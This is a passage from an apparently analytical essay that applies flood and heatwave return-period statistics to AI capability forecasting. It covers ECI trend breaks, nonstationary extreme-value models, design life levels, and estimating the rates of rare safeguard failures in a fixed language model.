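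For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to the company's internal evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions. Much of the evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR did publish a graph of Anthropic's models on a capability index, with a recent trend of 29 points a year. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew the graph in several ways and found that it fits a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR had argued against interpreting the graph as a jump alone.

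nostalgebraist offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI-assisted research. If OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025 had separate causes, one might expect progress to be four times as fast as it originally was. Instead, each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. Anthropic's change could therefore be the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because agents in 2024 were not good enough.

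In Epoch AI's table, Anthropic's best ECI score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus, in February 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, and then by 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5. The second rate is 1.7 times the first, or 2.6 times if the earlier period starts at Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead. OpenAI's scores show that a few months of data can prove little. Its best score rose at 21 points a year between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, and then did not rise at all between late April and mid-August 2026.

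More direct estimates also vary. In a July note on the cost of improving algorithms, METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of about fourfold at Anthropic and about twofold in METR's own work, and urges caution about both. According to METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research, Thomas Kwa argued that coding agents alone plausibly make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, based on an eightfold rise in the code its contributors merge each day. But higher productivity does not speed up progress by the same factor if researchers have to wait for experiments to run.

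When METR let agents work on NanoGPT by themselves, the gains were modest. METR estimated that human contributors need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. Depending on the model, people became better value than the agent at a budget between $0 and $3,000. The top of that range, reached by the best agents, is about the cost of a single 1% improvement by humans. Researchers working with agents might do much better, but METR did not test this.

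### Which causes have a predictable future

Under the hydrologists' rule, an analyst should include a change over time only if its mechanism is known and its future course is predictable.

| Driver of progress | Is its effect known? | Is its future course predictable? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, it explains much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 | Partly: it cannot outgrow total compute for long, but when it will slow down is uncertain |
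| Computing power | Yes, though its share of the gains is disputed | For a year or two, from data centres under construction |
| Better data and training methods | At small scale | No |
| AI-assisted research | Its direction is plausible, its size is not known | No |

For the third driver, even well-measured past progress gives little guidance about the future. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's public data and methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. These figures don't show how much better the data can still get, or whether the same split holds for the largest models.

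Computing power comes closest to meeting both conditions, but it can't be used to forecast ability without the other three. AI-assisted research is the hardest to extrapolate, because it could speed up its own progress. In February 2026, Kwa used a simple model to estimate that AI research would be 99% automated by around 2032. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. An analyst who used either date to set the future trend would add a guess to the model.

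The 2024 break in the trend, when reasoning models arrived, is easier to handle because, like a completed dam, it changed conditions for good. Developers are not going back to the older kind of model, so an analyst can set aside the earlier data or adjust it to present conditions. The jump in capability should last, but the faster progress that followed may not continue.

### Pace and surprises

All of this evidence concerns the average pace of progress, but a return period for capability jumps also depends on how far individual models land from the trend. The two can change separately. If only the pace changes, the analyst needs a new trend line but can keep the old distribution of distances from it. Large jumps become more common if those distances grow, even when the average pace stays the same.

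The data support a change of pace. The difference between Epoch AI's two ECI slopes is nearly six times its standard error, and more than four times when GPT-4 is excluded. These figures overstate the certainty because they treat successive records as independent, but the difference is large enough to allow for that. An analyst who kept using the old line would soon underestimate new models. The two lines separate by about 8 points a year, so after five months the average reasoning model would be more than 3 points further above the old line.

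To see whether surprises have changed in size, we can measure how far each record-setting model lies from the line fitted to its group. The standard deviation of these distances is 2.0 points for the ten models without reasoning and 1.2 for the thirteen with it. Surprises seem to have become smaller, although a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.09. But the direction of the change depends on one model, GPT-4, from March 2023. If we leave it out and refit the line for models without reasoning, their standard deviation falls from 2.0 to 0.5. Surprises then seem to have more than doubled, with a p-value of about 0.02.

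The reasoning models' 90% intervals imply a measurement error with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which is more than the scatter around their line. The models share some of this error, so we can't simply subtract it from the scatter, but the real surprises could be much smaller than 1.2 points.

The difference greatly affects the return period. If distances from the line follow a bell curve and there are 6.9 records a year, a record more than 3 points above the line has a return period of about 23 years when the standard deviation is 1.2 points, and about 2 years when it is 2.0 points. To reliably detect a 50% increase in the scatter, an analyst would need about 50 records on each side of the change, or roughly seven years of data before it and seven after.

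Claude Fable 5.2's score could be a one-off surprise or a sign that the pace has increased. It is about 6 points above the extended reasoning line, while none of the thirteen models used to fit that line was more than 1.7 points above it. Part of the 6-point gap may come from the new scoring method. Later records should fall back towards the line if the score was a one-off, but move further above it if the pace has increased.

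## Letting the tail change over time

If the pace of AI progress has changed, an analyst can build the change into the tail model instead of fitting one fixed curve to the whole record. Climate scientists routinely do this for heat and rainfall. Their methods work well when the change is slow, but they failed badly on a heatwave in 2021.

### The formulas

In a nonstationary GEV distribution, the location μ and scale σ follow a covariate c, meaning some quantity with a known value in each year t, while the shape ξ stays fixed:

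μ_t = μ₀ + μ₁c_t

ln σ_t = φ₀ + φ₁c_t

ξ_t = ξ

The covariate can be the calendar year or a measured driver, such as the amount of greenhouse gas in the air. Modelling the logarithm of the scale keeps the scale positive. Each year has its own GEV distribution and its own chance of exceeding a given level. If the shape is negative, the upper limit μ_t − σ_t/ξ also changes over time.

The simplest version lets only the location parameter change. Subtracting μ₁c_t from every observation then leaves a series with one fixed distribution, so the model amounts to removing a trend and fitting an ordinary tail to the remainder. More elaborate versions use several drivers. *Explaining the unexplainable* (Zhang, Risser and colleagues, 2023) models the hottest summer day in the US Pacific Northwest. The location parameter depends on greenhouse gases, drought, El Niño and whether the area around a weather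 station had become urban, and the scale depends on greenhouse gases and El Niño. Including the shape, the model has nine coefficients per station.

For peaks over threshold, the number of exceedances per year can change as well. The expected number of events above a level x in year t is

λ_t [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ_t]^(−1/ξ), with ln λ_t = α + βc_t

where u is the threshold and σ_t is now the scale of the generalized Pareto distribution. The teaching notes *Alternative Characterisation and Improved Inferences* give this scale in terms of the GEV parameters as σ + ξ(u − μ), so it usually changes whenever the location does. Take the hypothetical river with a shape of −0.2, a location of 20 feet and a scale of 2 feet, and set the threshold at 24 feet. If the location rises to 22 feet, exceedances go from one every 13 years to one every 3, and the generalized Pareto scale goes from 1.2 to 1.6 feet.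 An analyst who lets only the rate change would underestimate the largest floods.

The shape could follow a covariate too, but analysts rarely allow it. Risser, Zhang and Wehner (2024), in *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves*, describe a constant shape as standard practice for heatwaves. One reason is that a change in shape is very hard to measure. Suppose an analyst with 100 exceedances and a shape near zero compares the first 50 with the last 50. The shape estimate from each half has a standard error of 0.14, and the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.2. Raising the shape from zero to 0.2 adds 16 feet to the hypothetical river's 1,000-year flood, so noise in the estimated change could be larger than any real change. Another reason is that theory seldom predicts how the shape should change. Physics gives good reasons to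 expect hotter summers as greenhouse gases accumulate, but much less guidance on whether the tail should become heavier.

### How slow the change has to be

Once the odds change, the formula T = 1/p is no longer exact, because it treats this year's odds as permanent. Calvani and Perona (2026), in *Return period analysis of weakly non-stationary processes with trends*, worked out when it is still a good approximation. They call a process weakly nonstationary if its return period changes slowly enough:

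|dT/dt| ≤ a

The analyst chooses a small number a, which limits how many years the return period can rise or fall per calendar year. With a = 0.05, a 100-year flood can become no more frequent than a 99.5-year flood over a decade.

From this condition they derive the largest trend the method can tolerate. Suppose the number of events per year grows in a straight line, by a fraction k of its starting value each year. With yearly data, the limit is

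k = (a/T) × 1/[(T − 1) ln(T/(T − 1))]

For long return periods the last factor is close to 1, so k is roughly a/T. For a 100-year event and a = 0.05, the number of events can grow by at most 0.05% a year. The average size of events must grow even more slowly, because the chance of an extreme is very sensitive to it. In Calvani and Perona's example, with 73 events a year, the average size can grow only about a tenth as fast as the number.

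At a = 0.05, the approximation differed by roughly 5% from the exact average wait, which takes every future year's odds into account, for all the return periods tested. The error was larger for larger a, and for small a it is about equal to a. If events become more frequent at the maximum permitted rate, their frequency rises by a fraction a over one return period, which shortens the average wait by about the same fraction.

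AI progress is much too fast to meet this condition. If the number of jumps per year doubles every two years, it grows at a continuous rate of ln 2/2, or 0.35 a year. That rate is within the limit a/T only if T is at most 0.05/0.35 = 0.14 years, which is less than two months. A jump with a 15-year return period would have a 7.5-year return period two years later. That is an average fall of 3.75 years per calendar year, 75 times the limit of 0.05. The condition would hold for such a jump only if the number of jumps per year took about 200 years to double.

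Loosening the condition doesn't help much. With a = 1, events with return periods of up to about three years would qualify, but the approximation would be poor. Using months instead of years makes no real difference either, because a is a ratio of two lengths of time.

If progress doubles because each gain is twice as large, the effect is even greater. Under the exponential curve fitted to the twelve record gains, doubling the mean gain from 2.15 to 4.3 points cuts the return period of a 10-point gain from 15 years to 1.5 years.

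The condition might still hold for surprises measured from the trend, if only the pace changes and the size of the surprises does not. But the analyst must then know the trend line. Calvani and Perona also assume that the trend is known, and say that users should compare the permitted trend with a forecast. In their example of a 25-year event with a = 1, the central forecast exceeds the limit after about 13 years.

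### Speed and level

A fast trend also makes it more likely that a new record will beat the old one by a wide margin. *Increasing probability of record-shattering climate extremes* (Fischer, Sippel and Knutti, 2021) used climate models to study heat extremes of this kind, and found that their probability depends on how fast the world is warming, not on how warm it already is.

Fischer, Bador and colleagues (2025), in *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate*, give a general formula for this chance, which usually has to be solved numerically. There is a simple answer if yearly maxima are independent and have a shape of zero and a constant scale σ. The chance that year n beats every earlier year by more than a margin d is

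1/(1 + e^(d/σ) × S)

where S is the sum of e^(−(μ_n − μ_s)/σ) over all earlier years s. Each earlier year adds to S according to how close its typical maximum was to this year's. In a steady climate every past year counts fully, so S keeps growing and wide-margin records become rarer. In a warming climate the distant past hardly counts, because even its hottest days would be unremarkable now. S then settles at a value that depends on the speed of warming.

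The table shows the yearly chance of breaking the heat record by more than one standard deviation in a hypothetical town. The temperature on the town's hottest day of the year has a scale parameter of 1 °C, and therefore a standard deviation of 1.28 °C.

| Climate | Yearly chance |
|---|---|
| Steady for 100 years | 0.3% |
| Warming by 0.05 °C a year for 100 years | 1.4% |
| Warming by 0.1 °C a year for 100 years | 2.8% |
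| The same, 20 years after the warming stops | 0.9% |
| The same, 50 years after the warming stops | 0.5% |

Doubling the speed of warming doubles the chance. At 0.1 °C a year, the chance is just under 3% after both 50 and 100 years of warming, although the town is 5 °C hotter at 100 years than at 50. Once the warming stops, the chance falls even though the town stays hot. Fischer likewise told Allen (2021), in *Rapidly increasing chance of record-shattering heat extremes*, that the chance would decline within a few decades if temperatures stabilised at 1.5, 2 or 2.5 °C of warming.

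Projections for heat records broken by any margin follow the same pattern. Fischer, Bador and colleagues report that all-time daily heat records on land were about four times as frequent in 2016–2024 as they would be in a stable climate. By the end of the century, the ratio reaches 15.7 in a high-emission scenario but falls to 2.9 and 1.8 in two low-emission ones. They also find that the warming trend affects wide-margin records more when the tail has a ceiling than when it is heavy.

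For AI, the result suggests that new models will beat the previous best score by wide margins more often when progress is fast than when it is slow, however capable the models have become. If the gains from reinforcement learning fade, as some forecasters expected, a return period calculated from the fast years would be too short. But a wide-margin record on a steep trend line isn't a capability jump, so an analyst has to decide whether the return period is for wide-margin records or for capability jumps.

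### A heatwave above the ceiling

In late June 2021, a heatwave hit the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada. In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) averaged temperatures over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. This average reached 39.7 °C in 2021, when the previous record was 34.0 °C.

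Philip and colleagues used a GEV distribution whose location rose with global mean temperature while its scale and shape stayed fixed. Fitted to the data up to 2020, it described past summers very well, but its upper bound of 35.5 ± 1.3 °C implied that the heatwave was impossible. They tried three ways of treating the event.

| Treatment of 2021 | Estimated shape | Return period of the heatwave |
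|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | −0.4 | Infinite |
| Leave it out, but reject any curve with a ceiling below 39.7 °C | −0.2 | At least 10,000 years |
| Include it | −0.2 | About 1,000 years (at least 100) |

Leaving the heatwave out gives an answer that is plainly wrong. Requiring a ceiling high enough to allow it makes the curve fit earlier summers noticeably worse. Including it can make it look too common, because nobody would have done the study if it hadn't happened. Philip and colleagues found none of the three options fully satisfying but chose to include the heatwave, partly because they had based the study area on where people live and not on where temperatures were highest. They concluded that without human-caused warming the heatwave would have been at least 150 times rarer and about 2 °C cooler.

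The 1,000-year figure assumes that the heatwave was very bad luck under the same distribution as earlier summers. Philip and colleagues acknowledged that feedbacks might instead have amplified the heat and put the event in a different population. According to Zhang and colleagues, Bercos-Hickey and co-authors found some support for this, because adding the 2021 temperatures made the GEV fit significantly worse at many stations. But McKinnon and Simpson found that a climate model can produce comparable events without special adjustment, though only about once in 100,000 years. Eos' *Characteristics of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave* reports that they also found that the region's summer maximum temperatures had not been rising faster than its average.

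Later papers mostly attribute the failure to the estimate of the ceiling. Zhang and colleagues analysed 438 weather stations using data up to 2020. When they fitted each station separately, with greenhouse gases as the only driver, the 2021 heat exceeded the estimated ceiling at over 38% of them. Adding the other drivers reduced this to 28%. Requiring nearby stations to have similar coefficients reduced it to 10.3%, and accounting for one heatwave hitting many stations at once reduced it to 3.4%. Most of the improvement came from pooling data across stations.

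Zhang and colleagues built their model after the heatwave, so they knew what it had to explain. Risser and colleagues ran a broader test on 1,545 extreme readings from around the world that they had kept out of the fitting. They attribute about 70% of the apparently impossible temperatures to weak statistical methods. Zeder, Sippel and colleagues explain part of the problem in *The Effect of a Short Observational Record on the Statistics of Temperature* (2023). They used climate simulations and artificial data to show that fits to short records tend to underestimate high return levels, which makes rare heatwaves look rarer than they are. This bias has grown in recent decades as the warming trend has strengthened.

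Philip and colleagues had a well-understood driver and a sound model of its effect on the location, but their estimate still failed because decades of data were not enough to estimate the shape reliably. The maximum-likelihood fit to the twelve AI record gains also has a shape of about −0.4, and its ceiling of 7.4 points rests on far less data, so it would be unwise to treat a larger gain as impossible. Krakauer (2024), in *Extending the blended generalized extreme value distribution*, offers a version of the GEV distribution without a hard ceiling and shows that it forecasts heat and sea-level extremes better than the standard one. An AI analyst could use it too, but removing the ceiling is not enough to determine how likely a very large gain is.

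### A detrended model for AI

The same approach gives a simple model of capability jumps. First fit a trend line to the frontier and measure each model's distance from it:

score = m₀ + m₁t + r

Here r is the surprise, in points on the ECI. Next, fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the surprises above some threshold u. Finally, let their yearly rate depend on a driver E, such as computing power or research effort:

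ln λ_t = α + β ln E_t

If β is 0, the driver has no effect. If β is 1, doubling research effort doubles the number of surprises per year, and if β is 2, it quadruples the number.

| Part of the model | Parameters | Data available |
|---|---|---|
| Trend line for reasoning models | 2 | 13 record-setting models up to June 2026, and 3 since |
| Scale and shape of large surprises | 2 | Perhaps two or three models |
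| Rate of large surprises and its response to the driver | 2 | The same two or three |
| Response of their size to the driver, if included | 1 | The same two or three |

The figure of two or three assumes a threshold of 1 point. If distances from the line follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, about a fifth of the original thirteen models should be more than 1 point above it. Zhang and colleagues estimated nine coefficients per station, but they had up to 71 summers of data at each station and could also use data from neighbouring stations. Here, up to five parameters would depend on two or three surprises.

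The response to the driver is especially hard to estimate. Suppose an analyst sets the threshold so low that all fifteen records since o1-mini, which span 2.2 years, count as events. Even if they were evenly spread, the 95% interval for the factor by which their rate changes each year would run from less than one half to more than two. With only three events, it would run from about one sixth to about six.

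The drivers are also hard to tell apart, because computing power and research effort have both risen throughout the AI record. El Niño and drought come and go, so climate researchers can compare summers with and without them. If computing power grows by a constant percentage each year, its logarithm rises in a straight line, and a model that uses this logarithm fits the past exactly as well as one that uses the date. Their forecasts differ only when that growth rate changes, which is when an analyst most needs to know which model is right.

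Pooling could help, as it did for the heatwave. An analyst could fit separate trend lines for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and assume that their surprises have the same distribution. But each line adds two parameters, and the companies are scored on the same benchmarks, so their scores share measurement errors. The analyst could also pool only a few frontier companies, compared with hundreds of weather stations.

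Claude Fable 5.2 is about 6 points above the trend line, and we face the same choice with it as with the 2021 heatwave. The gap is five times the standard deviation of the thirteen models used to fit the line. If we leave Fable 5.2 out of the fit and assume a bell curve with 6.9 records a year, a surprise that large has a return period of about half a million years. If we include it and keep the line fixed, the standard deviation rises to about 2 points and the return period falls to about 100 years. We could also decide that the pace has increased and draw a steeper line, in which case the model may not be a surprise.

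### Forecasting the driver

To calculate a future return period, an analyst must supply the future value of the driver, even if the model is perfectly estimated. Climate scientists handle the same problem with emission scenarios. As a rough AI equivalent, the table covers a 3-point surprise with a return period of 23 years today, under scenarios in which research effort in two years is between two and eight times its present level. It shows what the return period would be at that point if conditions then stayed the same.

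| Response to research effort | Effort doubles | Effort grows fourfold | Effort grows eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 23 years | 23 years | 23 years |
| β = 1 | 12 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| β = 2 | 6 years | 17 months | 4 months |

Even if β were known to be 1, the estimates would still vary fourfold, entirely because the forecast of research effort is uncertain. When β is also unknown, they range from 4 months to 23 years. A stationary model leaves out this uncertainty because it holds the driver constant.

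The choice of driver determines how much of the uncertainty an analyst can reduce. Computing power is easier to forecast than research effort, at least for a year or two. AI now does some of the research, so future research effort depends partly on the capability jumps that the statistical model is supposed to predict. The analyst also has to forecast the trend line, because if progress is 3 points a year faster than expected, the average new AI model will look like a 3-point surprise within a year.

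## Stating the risk when it changes each year

A tail model with changing odds gives a separate exceedance probability for each future year, p₁ for the first, p₂ for the second, and so on. Anyone deciding how much to spend on precautions will want fewer numbers. When the yearly probability is constant, its reciprocal is both the average wait for the event and the time in which the expected number of events reaches one. When the probability changes, these two times differ, and hydrologists have used "return period" for both.

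### One event, four answers

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening this year, and the chance doubles every year until the event becomes certain in the eighth.

| Year | Yearly probability | Return period at that year's odds | Expected number of events so far | Chance of at least one so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 years | 0.01 | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 50 years | 0.03 | 3% |
| 3 | 4% | 25 years | 0.07 | 7% |
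| 4 | 8% | 12.5 years | 0.15 | 14% |
| 5 | 16% | 6.3 years | 0.31 | 28% |
| 6 | 32% | 3.1 years | 0.63 | 51% |
| 7 | 64% | 1.6 years | 1.27 | 82% |
| 8 | 100% | 1 year | 2.27 | 100% |

If the odds stopped changing today, the average wait for this event would be 100 years, so an analyst who looks only at this year's odds will call it a 100-year event.

To get the actual average wait, we add up the chances that the wait reaches each year. It always includes year one, it includes year two if nothing happens in year one, and so on:

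Expected wait = 1 + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) + …

In this example, the expected wait is 1 + 0.99 + 0.970 + 0.931 + 0.857 + 0.720 + 0.489 + 0.176, or about 6.1 years. Olsen and colleagues proposed defining the return period this way in 1998, and Salas and Obeysekera applied the definition to engineering design in 2014. Calvani and Perona still use it as the exact value that their approximation is meant to match.

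Parey and colleagues (2007) instead count events. Their return period is the number of years n for which

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_n = 1

In the example, the expected number of events is 0.63 after six years and 1.27 after seven, so it passes one during the seventh year. Cooley's 2013 review covers both definitions.

The remaining option is to choose a period and give the probability of at least one event in it:

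Probability over n years = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

The chance of at least one event over five years is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84, or 28%. Someone who heard "100-year event" and used the stationary formula would get 4.9%, when the risk is nearly six times that.

### What an average wait leaves out

Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, raise two objections to using the expected wait. One is that it no longer determines the rest of the distribution when the odds change each year. With constant odds, an average wait of 6.1 years would mean a 16% chance of the event in the first year and a 59% chance over five years. In the doubling example, the average wait is the same, but the chances are 1% and 28%.

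They also object that the expected wait depends on what happens after the period the planner cares about. The table shows how the doubling example changes if the odds follow a different pattern after year five.

| Yearly probability after year five | Expected wait | Expected number of events reaches one | Five-year probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling | 6.1 years | In year 7 | 28% |
| Stays at 16% | 9.2 years | In year 10 | 28% |
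| Returns to 1% | 77 years | In year 74 | 28% |

A planner with a five-year horizon faces the same risk in all three cases, but the return period varies more than tenfold. Slower changes can cause the same problem. Rootzén and Katz describe a hypothetical dike where the location and scale parameters of the yearly flood distribution grow each year by 0.2% of their starting values. For one flood level, the expected wait is 251 years if the trend continues forever and 788 years if it stops after 50 years.

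When the yearly probability of an event falls over time, the expected wait can be infinite. For example, if the probability starts at 1% and halves every year, the event has about a 2% chance of ever happening. Both definitions then give an infinite return period, although nearly all of that 2% risk falls within the first five years.

Another drawback of setting the expected number of events to one is that it fixes the chance of at least one event at about 63%, however the yearly probabilities change. This holds when those probabilities are small, because the chance is then about 1 − e^(−m), where m is the expected number of events. Rootzén and Katz call a 63% risk "completely unacceptable" if the event would be a catastrophe. An engineer who wants to limit the risk to 5% needs a definition that lets them choose the probability.

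### Design life level

Rootzén and Katz's alternative is the design life level, the size of event that has a chosen probability of being exceeded during a chosen span of calendar years. For the hypothetical dike, they write that "the 2015–2064 5% highest water level is 11.5 m". This means there is a 1 in 20 risk that the biggest flood in those years will be higher than 11.5 metres. If the odds had stayed as they were in 2015, the level would have been 10.9 metres. For a dike in use from 2065 to 2114, the level is 12.6 metres.

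The calendar dates matter because two periods of equal length can carry very different risks. In the doubling example, the probability for years one to five is 28%. If nothing happens in the first two years, the probability for years three to seven is 82%, though both are forecasts for "the next five years".

A single probability for the whole period can also hide a high risk in the final year. Rootzén and Katz offer a companion measure, the minimax design life level, which limits the risk in the worst year. For their dike, a level of 12.0 metres keeps the risk below 1 in 1,000 in every year from 2015 to 2064. In the doubling example, a regulator using this kind of rule would notice that year five, at 16%, accounts for about half of the five-year risk.

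### Whether to drop the term

The hydrologist Francesco Serinaldi, a critic of nonstationary flood models, argued in *Dismissing return periods!* (2014) that analysts should stop using return periods. A return period is calculated from exceedance probabilities and adds no information to them, but expressing the risk in years can lead people to misread it as a timetable. The problem is worse when the odds change each year, because "return period" then has several definitions that give different answers. The same happens with events that involve several variables, such as a flood's height and volume. Serinaldi recommends reporting the exceedance probability and the probability of failure over a design life instead.

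In *Hundred years of return period*, Volpi, Fiori and colleagues (2015) defend the term, which they trace to a 1914 paper by Fuller. They accept that the probability of failure can be the more appropriate measure, but think it may be harder to understand than the return period, which engineers use routinely. They also prove that the average gap between events is still 1/p when events are correlated in time, as long as the process is stationary.

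Floods with the same average gap between them can pose very different risks, as the earlier example of paired floods showed. Volpi and colleagues therefore propose an "equivalent return period", the time in which a correlated process reaches the failure probability that an independent one would reach in T years. Suppose a river has 100-year floods, but the year after one has a 50% chance of another. By their formula for simple processes like this, the equivalent return period, measured from the last flood, is about 63 years. In their examples, the adjustment makes little difference when the correlation between neighbouring years is below about 0.5.

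This defence doesn't help much with AI, because it drops the assumption of independence but keeps stationarity. Volpi and colleagues endorse a 1941 statement by the statistician Emil Gumbel that forecasts of this kind are possible only if no important change occurs during the record or the forecast period. An analyst could extend their idea to the doubling example by finding when the chance of at least one event reaches 63%, which happens in year seven. But this is another way to express a forecast of the yearly odds, and it is less direct than the five-year probability.

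Read and Vogel (2015), in *Reliability, return periods, and risk under nonstationarity*, study how the return period behaves when the odds change, and reach much the same conclusion as Serinaldi. Whether or not the odds change, they recommend replacing the return period with reliability, the probability that no event occurs during a planning period. In the doubling example, the five-year reliability is 72%.

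Other fields already state risk over a period of years. In *The '100-year flood' fallacy* (Oleson, 2014), Vogel says that earthquake engineers design for ground shaking with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, and that financial planners test whether a client's savings will last 30 years with 95% reliability. Vogel also thinks flood maps should carry a date, because the boundaries can change.

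Read and Vogel also connect floods to hazard functions, which medical researchers use to study survival and engineers use to study equipment failure. A hazard function gives the failure rate at each moment among the patients or machines that have survived until then. *Hazard function theory for nonstationary natural hazards* (Read and Vogel, 2015) sets this rate equal to the changing exceedance probability. The sum of this rate over time is the cumulative hazard H, which equals the expected number of events, and the probability of surviving that long is e^(−H). In one example, events grow 10% larger every ten years, and the expected number of "500-year events" reaches one after about 36 years.

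This method treats time as continuous, so it is only approximate for yearly probabilities. In the doubling example, H is 0.31 after five years, which gives a probability of 27% instead of the exact 28%. After seven years, when the yearly probabilities are large, the method gives 72% instead of 82%.

When the hazard changes over time, the average wait is not enough to describe the risk. If the odds are constant, waiting times follow an exponential distribution, which has a single parameter that the average determines. *Hazard function analysis for flood planning under nonstationarity* (Read and Vogel, 2016) found that a Weibull distribution reasonably approximates the waiting times for one type of flood whose odds change. A Weibull distribution has two parameters, one for the typical wait and one for how the hazard rises or falls, so many different Weibull curves have the same average.

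A return period is still convenient shorthand when the odds barely change over the planning period. For AI, the odds may change a lot within a year or two, so it is safer to give a probability between stated dates.

### Wording a claim about AI

The following claim sounds precise but is badly stated:

> A 10-point jump in AI capability is an eight-year event.

The eight-year figure is the earlier estimate from fifteen record gains on the ECI, with a shape parameter of zero. But "10 points" in the claim could mean either a gain over the previous record or a distance from the trend. The claim also omits the dates, the assumption that the odds stay constant, and the choice of tail.

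A better statement of the risk defines the event as a new AI model beating the previous record by more than 10 points, and the period as 2027 to 2029. Several such gains could occur in one year, so the statistical model gives an expected number for each year. If m is the total of those numbers over the three years, the probability of at least one such gain is 1 − e^(−m). At the present rate of one every eight years, m is 3/8 and the probability is 31%.

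The table shows how this changes with the shape of the tail and the path of the yearly rate. Each path starts at the present rate in 2027, and the rate then halves, stays the same or doubles in each of the next two years.

| Shape parameter | Rate halves each year | Rate stays the same | Rate doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 0 | 20% | 31% | 58% |
| +0.3 | 35% | 52% | 82% |

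A better claim would be:

> As of December 2026, we estimate a 31% chance that a new model will beat the previous ECI record by more than 10 points between January 2027 and December 2029. This assumes that such gains remain as frequent as the data since September 2024 imply, and that their sizes have an exponential tail. The chance is 20% if their frequency halves each year and 58% if it doubles each year. With other tails we considered, the chance could be anywhere from 0.2% to 82%.

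This is much longer and sounds less confident, but readers can check it against events and see which assumption they disagree with. The claim should also name the version of the index, because Epoch AI changed its scoring method in 2026, which changed past scores.

The range from 0.2% to 82% covers nine combinations of assumptions, some more plausible than others. It is not a confidence interval, and it leaves out the choice of threshold and the error in each score. Sampling error would widen it further. For example, Rootzén and Katz estimated a 50-year design life level of 121 mm from 75 years of rainfall data in Manjimup, Australia, with a standard error of 36 mm. Serinaldi and Kilsby have doubts about nonstationary models, so an analyst should include the constant-odds estimate in the range, as the table does.

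Some readers will still need one number, for instance to set an insurance premium. The analyst can weight the models by plausibility and average their probabilities, but should not average their return periods. With a constant rate, the three shapes give return periods of about 900, 8 and 4 years. Their average is about 300 years, equivalent to a 1% chance over three years, whereas averaging the three models' probabilities over the same period gives 28%. The 900-year figure dominates the average return period even though the other two models imply a substantial risk.

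A developer who wants to know how large a jump to prepare for needs the design life level. If the rate stays the same, the gain with a 5% chance of being exceeded between 2027 and 2029 is 9 points when the tail's shape parameter is −0.3, 15 points when it is zero and 29 points when it is +0.3. If the rate doubles each year, the 15-point figure rises only to 17. The uncertain shape of the tail therefore affects the design life level more than changes in the rate do.

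## Safeguard failures of one fixed model

Estimates for capability jumps are very uncertain because there are few record gains to fit and the process behind them keeps changing. Both problems are much smaller for the safeguards of a single AI model after its training ends. The model's parameters no longer change, so its chance of failing on a given request stays the same. Each trial is a query rather than a year, so a developer can run many thousands of them before release.

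It is less safe to assume that failures are independent, because a user who gets a refusal may ask again, and failures can then cluster. In a test, the developer can avoid this clustering by drawing queries at random.

### A return period counted in queries

If a model fails on a fraction p of queries, its return period is 1/p queries. Dividing that by the number of queries per day gives the return period in days. The table covers a model that fails once per million queries.

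| Queries per day | Average wait for a failure | Chance of at least one failure in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 days | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 day | 63% |
| 1 billion | 86 seconds | Almost 100% |

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the middle row as an example and gives the daily chance of a failure as about 1. That figure is the expected number of failures per day, not the chance of at least one.

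Measuring the return period in queries also removes changes in usage as a source of nonstationarity. If usage grows tenfold, the wait in days falls to a tenth, but the return period in queries doesn't change.

An acceptable return period can be extremely long. A developer who serves a million queries a day and wants at most a 1% chance of any failure in a year needs a return period of about 36 billion queries. Direct testing can't establish a return period that long. After n queries without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so the developer would need more than 100 billion test queries without a failure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a large-scale test that can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only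 about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million.

### Early work on small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether it is possible to estimate the probability of a rare output without observing it in ordinary samples. They used three small language models and chose outputs that occur on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They found the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, usually too few for plain sampling to produce the output even once.

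The best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common and corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as common in the new distribution as in the original, each draw of it counts as a thousandth of a draw. Other methods fitted a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and read the estimate from its tail. These did less well, and the simplest, which fitted a bell curve, barely beat giving the same estimate every time.

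Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with the formula

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

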